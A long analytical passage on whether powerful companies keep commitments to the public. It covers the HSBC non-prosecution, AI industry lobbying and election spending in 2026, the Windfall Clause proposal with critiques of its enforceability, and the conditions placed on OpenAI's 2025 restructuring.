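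In 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published *Too Big to Jail*, a report on the decision not to prosecute HSBC, based largely on Treasury records. The staff found that the Justice Department's own money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, but the department's leaders, including Attorney General Eric Holder, overruled it because they feared the effect on the financial system. HSBC might have lost its American charter if convicted. In September 2012 Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had warned the head of the US Federal Reserve by letter that prosecuting the bank could spread financial trouble through Europe and Asia. The staff also found that Holder gave HSBC a take-it-or-leave-it deadline, and that the bank won significant changes to the terms after the deadline had passed. The staff had a partisan interest in embarrassing a Democratic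 administration, but the records they quoted were genuine.

Holder had nearly confirmed the central finding in March 2013, when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges could harm the national or even the world economy. In May he told a House committee that people had misconstrued this remark and that no bank was beyond prosecution. The House staff concluded that he had misled Congress.

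Later cases partly support the clarification. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, two other very large foreign banks, pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, and neither collapsed. Prosecutors had first consulted the regulators, who let both banks keep their licences. A government can convict a huge bank if it removes the most dangerous consequence, the loss of licences, but this also removes much of the deterrent.

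On this evidence, HSBC's treatment does not meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement for capture. The best-documented pressure came from the bank's home state, and British ministers had their own good reasons to fear a banking crisis. A firm can be large enough to get lenient treatment without asking for it, and stricter lobbying rules would not change that.

The settlement was itself a commitment, and only the prosecutors could enforce it. The judge who approved it in 2013 tried to supervise how the bank carried it out, but in 2017 an appeals court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Justice Department dropped the charges that December.

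### Zingales's circle

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which money buys political power and political power protects and increases the money. A dominant company can use its unusually high profits to influence politicians and regulators. If they respond by restraining competitors or overlooking violations, the company stays dominant and has more to spend on further influence.

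Competition usually interrupts the circle by reducing the profits that pay for influence. Zingales does not think the circle is inevitable. He says its strength depends on factors such as the independence of prosecutors and judges, the state of the news media and the rules on campaign finance. His remedies include stricter antitrust enforcement and tighter limits on officials taking jobs in the industries they regulate.

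The studies of banks and fraud support the claim that influence brings leniency. The rest of the cycle is harder to show, because few researchers have followed the same company from profit to influence and back to profit. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in 2003 why there was so little money in American politics, given the value of what governments hand out. If a dollar of contributions reliably bought many dollars of favours, companies would presumably give far more. Contributions may buy little, or officials may respond to what a company could spend as well as to what it does spend.

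### AI companies in Washington

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early account of capture in AI policy. The experts worried mostly about corrosive capture, which leads to weak rules or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews record what a small group of specialists suspected, so they fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, which fits the experts' worry, but no published evidence shows that the companies are the reason it has none.

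Spending on lobbying has grown quickly since the interviews. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second quarter, which brought Anthropic's spending for the year above its 2025 total. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Both companies still spend little compared with older technology companies. The advocacy group Issue One (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working that quarter for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, more than one for every two members of Congress.

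Much more money went into elections. The largest AI group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. In its official filing, Leading the Future (2026) reported raising $50.3 million between August and December 2025. According to NOTUS (2026), it told reporters that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million. Voters cannot easily check the larger figure because one affiliate is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

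By the end of March 2026 the super PAC had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that four people had given $75 million of it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. This fits Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily than large ones.

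Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Over 40% of that went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future campaigned against Bores, who lost his primary to Micah Lasher, another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

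### The November 2026 midterms

The AI groups became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats. The table gives the results of some competitive races, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

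| Race | Main spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
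| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

At least $2.5 million of the money for Graham came from Building the Future, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network that began running advertisements only in mid-October. On 1 December Transformer still showed no donations to the PAC because its fundraising figures stopped at the end of September. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, made the support a liability for Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline".

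The groups can still point to many victories, because most of their candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how little such totals mean, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Its spokesman cited a success rate of about 92%, but Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money given to a sure winner cannot change the result, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. White also argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its losses have weakened that fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

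### Hostile voters and rival interests

The 2026 midterms support a common objection to capture theory, that an industry's opponents can organise too. Stigler's argument is strongest when voters don't notice how a policy harms them, and by then voters were paying attention to AI. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that this backlash helped Democrats win control of Congress.

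How much it helped is uncertain. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as "AI boosters", but Republicans in Congress generally leaned towards supporting data centres, so a bad year for the party would have produced a similar list.

Rival firms can also check one another. Public First spent heavily against Leading the Future, and in Colorado its side won. But Anthropic and OpenAI might not disagree about a rule that cost them both money. A safety standard that Anthropic already meets may also burden its competitors more than it burdens Anthropic, and Stigler expected companies to seek this kind of regulation.

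Stigler's own data show industries resisting regulation that favored others at their expense. Farmers who owned trucks helped to loosen the limits on trucks that suited the railroads, and states with many livestock farmers were slower to license veterinarians, whose fees the farmers paid. Film studios and record companies have likewise fought AI developers over copyright. Like the merchants who attacked the East India Company's monopoly, they are protecting their own income, and have little reason to spend money forcing an AI company to keep a promise to the public.

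Governments have their own leverage if they choose to use it. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, acknowledges that competition for investment makes them reluctant to regulate. But she points out in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that they control access to their markets and that public purchasing accounts for roughly 13% of GDP in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Governments can also reverse captured policies. In 1978, forty years after creating the airlines' regulator, Congress deregulated the industry over the objections of most large airlines.

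Public hostility will probably restrain AI companies most where the harm is easy to see. A data centre concentrates noise and electricity demand in one place, so its neighbours have a grievance and a reason to organise. An unpaid share of profits would cost each person in the world very little, and most would not know that a company owed it. If a regulator accepted the company's own low estimate of what it owed, the people who lost money would be as scattered as the consumers who paid for the oil quotas Stigler described.

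## The Windfall Clause and doubts about enforcing it, 2019–2023

The Windfall Clause is a detailed proposal for making AI companies owe the public a share of extreme profits. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, published it as a short paper in 2019 and a longer report in 2020. A company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would spend the money to benefit humanity. The company would pay little or nothing until its profits became a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output.

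The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a simpler version in 2014. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity as a whole. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a scale that rises in steps, like income tax.

### How much a company would owe

The payment depends on a company's annual pre-tax profit, measured as a share of gross world product (GWP), the combined output of all countries. Each rate applies only to the part of the profit within its bracket.

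| Profit as a share of GWP | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these numbers as an illustration. Because the brackets are shares of GWP, the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. A company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar it earns, so it has no reason to hold its profits down. The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Small early payments would get the company used to paying and make it harder for it to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

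Their worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion, with both figures in 2010 dollars.

- It pays nothing on the first $268 billion.
- It pays 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion.
- It pays 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total for the year is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. In general, a company whose profit P is between 1% and 10% of world output W owes 0.2P − 0.00191W.

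The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in its 2025 financial year. In 2025 prices, the company's profit would be about $7.4 trillion, over 40% more. Governments would probably be richer by 2060 too, so shares of world output make a fairer comparison. The company's profit is just under 1.9% of world output, while US federal revenue is now about 4.5% and British government revenue about 1.3%. If those shares lasted, the company's profit would be more than the British government's revenue but less than half of the US federal government's. The company would also be freer to spend its money, since profit is what remains after running costs, while a government's revenue has to cover pensions, schools and an army.

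In 2018 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits exceeded the first threshold. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of GWP, so it would have owed nothing. Apple has since passed the threshold. In its 2025 financial year it earned about $133 billion before tax, slightly more than 0.1% of GWP, and would have owed roughly $150 million. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of GWP.

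### Why a company might sign, and whether it could back out

Making the promise costs a company little, because it will probably never have to pay. Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. O'Keefe and colleagues reduced the value of each payment by a tenth for every year of delay, so the promise had an expected cost of about $649 million in 2019. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year. In return, a company making the promise might get easier recruitment, public goodwill and less risk of hostile legislation.

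This reasoning also addresses the worry that giving away half a trillion dollars would breach the duty of a Delaware company's directors to act in its interests. Courts judge a decision by what directors could reasonably expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that did not make the original grant improper.

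They also argue that American courts would treat the Clause as binding. If the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up charitable programmes, the Clause is an ordinary contract. Even without a promise in return, American courts are more willing to enforce a promise to a charity than other promises of gifts. Shareholders might ask a judge to block the payments, but Delaware judges are reluctant to take away the contract rights of an innocent outsider. In a dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso, a judge thought shareholders would probably prove their case against the directors. He still refused to rewrite the merger agreement, because the buyer had not agreed to the new terms.

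Companies would be less willing to sign once they could see a windfall coming, so O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive.

### The rule-of-law objection

Objection C.1 in the 2020 report is that the rule of law might not hold once a company earns windfall profits. Any company rich enough to owe a large sum under the clause would rank among the world's most powerful organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues describe three ways it could undermine enforcement: by defeating every legal challenge, by finding unanticipated loopholes, or by bribing, threatening or otherwise manipulating lawmakers, judges, witnesses and police.

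They suggest five measures that could help:

- Choose courts and governing law with a wide reach.
- Choose courts in places where enforcement is stable and works well.
- Give the distributors an ownership stake in the company.
- Make the company pay the distributors' legal fees.
- Give the distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court.

The first two measures strengthen a court's authority, but the court still needs a government willing to carry out its orders. Paying the distributors' fees would let a poor organisation sue a rich one if the money arrives in advance. If the company pays only after losing, the distributors have one more debt to collect from a company already refusing to pay. Sharing the AI has a similar weakness because the company would supply its opponent's legal help and could hand over an inferior version. An ownership stake is more promising because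 a shareholder already holds something of value. None of the five measures does much about bribery or threats.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that the Clause alone "probably cannot solve" the problem of companies that deliberately flout their obligations. The 2020 report adds that the Clause would slightly reduce the danger by leaving the company with less money.

### Leike's million-to-one ratio

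Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote a critique of the Clause in 2020, and O'Keefe published an excerpt with Leike's permission in *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike argues that if a company that signed the Clause came to make $11 trillion a year, it would be rational for it to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for that year alone. The contract would have to withstand that attack, but its drafters, working years before anyone knows whether there will be a windfall, might have $10 million if they are lucky, a millionth as much.

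Leike says he made the numbers up, and they don't fit the brackets. In the $268 trillion economy of the worked example, a company with a profit of $11 trillion would owe about $1.7 trillion, and it would make no sense to spend $10 trillion to avoid that. The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's version much better, which would have taken all profit above the first trillion. With the brackets, the ratio for a single year falls to about 170,000 to one. But a loophole that worked once would probably work again, and six years of payments would come to just over $10 trillion, so Leike's ratio is reasonable for a company that expects to avoid the payments permanently.

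Leike looked for real cases with a comparable imbalance in legal spending and found none, so he concludes that nobody has ever tested the legal system at a million to one. In the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, cigarette companies agreed to pay American states $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so the companies would have had to spend only about $8,000 for the ratio to reach a million to one. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners in 1990 over a leaflet attacking the company. The campaigners had no legal aid and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million pounds, a ratio in the hundreds. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of what they had written, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair.

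Neither case closely matches the Clause. Both ratios compare what two sides spent on the same lawsuit, whereas Leike's compares the cost of writing a contract with the cost of attacking it decades later. Drafting is cheap next to the sums at stake in most large contracts, and the distributor could hire more lawyers when the dispute began. The $8 billion is also a poor measure of the states' effort, because it was largely a reward the tobacco companies paid the states' lawyers after the settlement.

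The aftermath of the tobacco settlement is more useful, since the settlement created a long-term payment formula much like the Clause. One of its terms can reduce the companies' payments when they lose business to manufacturers that did not sign. The companies have used this term to dispute part of what they owe for almost every year since 2003, but they have still paid most of the money. Leike's worry about loopholes is realistic, but a loophole may reduce a payment without eliminating it.

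### Replies to Leike

Brad West, replying to O'Keefe's post, argued that once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, spending another billion dollars helps very little, and the result depends on the judge and the facts. Earlier cases support him. The Nawab of the Carnatic had excellent lawyers, but his suit against the East India Company failed. Standard Oil lost to Ohio's attorney general in 1892 even though it could outspend him many times over.

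But besides hiring lawyers, a company with $1.7 trillion at stake could lobby for a law cancelling the debt or back politicians who would pass one. The amount at stake is more than 20,000 times the $79 million that AI super PACs put into 68 seats in the 2026 elections. Those groups found that money has diminishing returns in politics too, but they had far less of it to spend.

Another reply is that the company would not be the only rich party. Richard Ngo, in a point Leike added as a footnote, observed that the people due to receive trillions would also have reason to spend trillions defending the Clause, if they could raise the money. Paolo Bova expected that an economy able to produce such a windfall would also contain wealthy governments and similarly large companies, some of which might pay to oppose the firm. He was unsure whether governments would treat the Clause as a priority. This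 doubt is serious, because a government that wanted the money for its own citizens could tax the company, and would gain little by helping a global charity collect the money first.

O'Keefe agreed with Bova and said this was partly why Leike's critique did not persuade him. He thought the worst arrangement would be a vast number of individual claimants, who would struggle to organise a lawsuit. He preferred one or a few distributors, each with enough at stake to sue. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) also questions whether "all humanity" could bring a class action. If nobody outside the company could sue, its managers would in practice decide how to spend the money, and they could favour their own political causes.

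O'Keefe also suggested borrowing standard terms from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and on where the company must be based. A rule on location might have stopped a move like Standard Oil's to New Jersey. His favorite idea was to turn the right to future payments into a security that investors could buy and sell. Professional investors would then have a financial reason to enforce the debt and to judge in advance whether the company would pay. If they expected it to avoid paying, the security would sell for very little.

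### Bridge on remedies in English law

While Leike worried about an enormously rich company, John Bridge, then a law student, found problems that would arise with a company of any size. In a series of posts that he shelved in 2023, he asked whether the Clause would work in several countries whose legal systems are based on English law. His *England & Wales & Windfalls* examines nine legal questions about England and Wales. He was most concerned about what a court would order if the company broke its promise, and he recommended having an experienced barrister check his analysis.

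**Speculative losses.** English courts usually award damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. But that party can recover only losses that seemed "not unlikely" when the two sides signed, and judges ignore a lost chance that they regard as "remote speculation". If a company sold its most promising AI system two years before the system produced large profits, the distributor would have to convince a judge that a single business unit had been about to earn more than 1% of world output. Bridge accepts that judges would be less sceptical once the company had actually earned the profits, so the problem mainly affects early breaches.

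This conflicts with the American case for the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues say that directors may sign because a windfall is so improbable. A company that later broke the contract could cite that improbability to argue that the distributor's loss was too remote to count.

Bridge considered having the contract state that a windfall was not remote speculation, so that the company could not claim otherwise. He thought an English court would probably strike this out as a penalty, because it could make the company liable for billions over an event that might never happen. Will Greenman, who commented on the series, suggested fixing the damages in advance, but a fixed sum large enough to matter could fail for the same reason. Bridge also considered letting a panel of experts value the loss, but the company would push for experts who were sceptical about AI, and would know more about its own systems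 than any of them.

The distributor would rather have an order for specific performance, which would make the company keep its promise. English judges grant such orders only when damages are inadequate, and they may decide that money is an adequate substitute for a promise of money. They will not grant one to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise. Bridge therefore advised against drafting the Clause as a pure gift. He also advised promising a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts sometimes treat shares as irreplaceable. A term requiring specific performance would probably not bind a judge, though it might discourage the company from breaking the contract.

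O'Keefe and colleagues considered whether a company might sell its AI to a firm that had not signed the Clause. They thought this would be pointless because the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe a share of it. Their argument assumes that the price reflects what the AI is worth. Bridge, adapting a comment by Greenman, describes a large shareholder who privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of triggering the Clause. The shareholder gets the company to sell the unit to a firm that has not signed, in exchange for that firm's shares, which the company then distributes to its own shareholders.

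If everyone else values the unit at $50 billion, the sale produces at most $50 billion of profit. That is less than 0.1% of world output, so the company owes nothing. When the unit starts earning trillions, the profits belong to the buyer, which never signed the clause and which the original shareholders partly own. A court will not undo the sale if the buyer acted in good faith, and the distributor would find bad faith very hard to prove.

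Bridge compares paying with breaking the contract and paying only if a court orders it. In the worked example, a company with a 50% chance of avoiding payment would expect to save about $244 billion a year by refusing, before legal costs and reputational damage. By the inequality for profitable breach, the company would be better off refusing even with a 90% chance of enforcement, unless it faced an extra cost of about $54 billion. Bridge calls this efficient breach, using the term more loosely than economists do. He acknowledges leaving out goodwill and the consciences of the people running the company.

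Some of Bridge's proposed repairs would interfere with the Clause's purpose. A general duty of good faith could cover unforeseen tricks, but English judges read such duties narrowly, so the contract would also need a list of specific prohibitions. If many companies signed and advertised it, the competition authority might treat this as collusion and the Clause could become void. Bridge thought this unlikely but still advised companies not to publicise their promises loudly, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues had counted on publicity to reward companies that signed and to encourage others.

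### Problems of drafting and problems of power

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether a small company with the same contract and a proportionally smaller debt could escape in the same way. If it could, the weakness is in the contract or the general law. If only a very large company could, better wording is unlikely to help much.

| Way of escaping | Could a small company do it? | What a contract could do |
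|---|---|---|
| Moving profits to a subsidiary | Yes | Bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits |
| Selling the AI early and cheaply | Yes | Require notice of any sale, so the distributor can ask a court to stop it |
| Arguing that the loss is speculative | Yes | Promise shares, or let experts value the loss |
| Relying on nobody being able to sue | Yes | Name a distributor and fund its lawyers in advance |
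| Paying the distributor to cancel the debt | Sometimes | Require an independent body to approve any change |
| Searching for loopholes at almost any cost | No | Keep the terms simple and add a duty of good faith |
| Getting the law changed, or threatening officials | Rarely | Almost nothing |
| Being too important for a government to punish | No | Almost nothing |

The first four are mostly work for lawyers, though Bridge doubted that lawyers could fully solve the problem of early sales. Paying for a release falls in between. Any debtor can ask for a release, but a company with trillions can offer a sum that the distributor's managers would find very hard to refuse, especially if the alternative is ten years in court.

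Both sides of a contract can also agree to drop a commitment, with no breach. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft once included a clause that limited Microsoft's rights if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The two companies could remove the clause without anyone else's consent, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that it was gone by April 2026.

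Careful drafting is worth the effort even against a company powerful enough to use the last two escapes. The East India Company defeated the Nawab with a legal argument about treaties, and Standard Oil kept its business together by lawfully moving to New Jersey. Neither had to openly defy a final judgment. Under a contract without easy ways out, a company would have to either pay or refuse publicly, and it could lose employees and customers if it refused. It is doubtful that these losses would outweigh keeping hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

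### Adoption by December 2026

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* reported no known case in 2023 of a firm signing one and setting up a legally binding trust to receive the money, and no company has announced one since. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to work for the benefit of humanity, as Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, but such general promises create no debt that a distributor could collect.

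OpenAI had the closest arrangement to the Clause when the Clause was new. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received a large stake and a right to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Like the Clause, that right depends on extraordinary success, and it has a named holder. However, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so complaining about a breach would have largely meant complaining about their own decisions.

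Anthropic's public benefit fund can also grow with the company's success. The increases depend on the company's value, which is harder to disguise than profit, and they could begin well before Anthropic earned close to 1% of world output. But they are optional, unlike payments under the Clause, which would be compulsory. The company says the fund might give to established nonprofits or directly to "specific populations". When Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported on the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, neither company had decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

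## OpenAI's founding promises before regulators and a jury, 2015–2026

OpenAI made its founding promises when it had no product and little money. By October 2025 investors valued it at about $500 billion, which makes it the fullest test so far of whether an AI developer's early commitments survive its growth. It is a fairly easy test, because the company was still losing billions of dollars a year and needed investors, so it was far weaker than the kind of firm the Windfall Clause was designed for.

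### A charity with a capped company inside it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders, so nobody could lawfully take its profits, and Musk gave about $38 million on that basis.

Donations did not cover the cost of computing. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says that its 2020 model GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT, released two years earlier. In 2019 the board created the capped for-profit subsidiary, which could sell stakes to investors and employees. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could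 make up to $1 billion before any further profit on that stake went to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal control of the subsidiary to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with the directors. Nearly all the employees backed him, many threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Only one of the four directors who had voted him out kept a seat. The board had not accused Altman of breaking any particular promise, but the episode showed that its legal control was of little use if the staff would not accept its decision.

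### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Newspapers put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, between 9% and 19% of the company.

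OpenAI acknowledged in its letter that the pressure to restructure came from investors. Many potential investors had declined because the existing structure did not offer ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on a near-term change of structure, in effect committing OpenAI to loosen its earlier promises.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each ask a court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, though neither could forbid it on their own authority. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of any Delaware nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit might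 have lasted longer than OpenAI's investors were willing to wait.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It replied to the petition ten days later. It did not address how far Bonta's authority over a Delaware charity extended, because it was by then cooperating with both offices.

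In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the advocacy group Public Citizen still urged the attorneys general to reject the deal. On 28 October 2025, both attorneys general allowed it to go ahead, with conditions.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the state's conditions. Jennings set out largely the same conditions in a formal statement that she did not object.

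The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares and last only as long as the Foundation holds them. The memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that carry votes for directors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, reports that the company's certificate of incorporation further limits the Foundation's control by letting two-thirds of the shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

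Because the two boards overlapped almost entirely, OpenAI promised that within a year at least a second director would serve only the Foundation. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. That made two independent directors out of 11, which the critical *OpenAI Report Card* calls the bare minimum. But OpenAI kept this promise, which specified a number and a date, as did the kind of promise Schelling thought people could hold each other to.

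On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the two. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair is barred from sitting on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

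Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had broken the safety promise. The committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution and on a contract that the company has to show only to the attorney general. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the resolution. The committee's part-time directors also have to judge the work of thousands of employees. The rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

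OpenAI must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice counts only if it includes all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A state court in San Francisco hears any dispute. The attorney general has no veto, so if he objects to a transaction, he may have as little as three weeks to persuade a judge to stop it. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and the parties can end it at any time by mutual consent, so a later attorney general could release OpenAI without asking anyone else.

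### The promise to stay in California

In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if political opposition blocked the restructuring. The company replied that it had no plans to leave. On the day the deal closed, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to move if the state sued.

Under the memorandum's first clause, the Foundation and the company will keep their headquarters in California, subject to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided that moving to Texas would better serve the mission, they could give notice and move. To stop them, Bonta would have to convince a judge that they were wrong about the mission. The clause also covers only headquarters, so OpenAI could move most of its researchers out of California without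 breaching it.

Leaving California would have helped OpenAI less than moving to New Jersey helped Standard Oil. OpenAI was already a Delaware corporation, and Jennings would have kept her authority over it wherever its offices were. California could still have supervised the charity as long as it had business or assets in the state. The threat to leave had more political than legal force. The memorandum is an agreement about charitable assets, yet it opens with the statement that OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact.

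Delaware had its own interests, since it earns fees from companies that incorporate there. Delaware Senator Chris Coons welcomed the deal in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) because it gave OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete" and reinforced the state's position in corporate governance.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit managed the whole enterprise before the restructuring and now mostly appoints directors and reviews safety. OpenAI had also excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and reserved it for the nonprofit to govern, so that the board could decide not to sell it. *Not For Private Gain* calls the loss of that right "poignant".

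In place of the cap on investors' returns, the Foundation received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, along with its conditional right to more shares. Whether this was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps, and V the total that the company eventually pays out. Under the old arrangement the nonprofit would have received V − C once V passed C. With its new shares it receives 0.26V. The old arrangement pays more when

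V − C > 0.26V, or V > C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C.

OpenAI has never published the caps in full, so suppose that C is $1 trillion.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The calculation leaves out a small capped stake the nonprofit also held, the dilution of its new shares as the company issues more, and its right to extra shares, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed when Not For Private Gain wrote. Including these would move the crossing point without changing the pattern. The Foundation does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if OpenAI earns the enormous profits the cap was meant for.

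Nobody with the power to insist on the cap did so. The cap benefited the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own directors agreed to drop it. Jennings's office examined whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price and did not block the exchange.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had funded into a business. In March 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to order an immediate halt to the restructuring. But according to Fortune (2025), she strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block it if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for its stated purpose.

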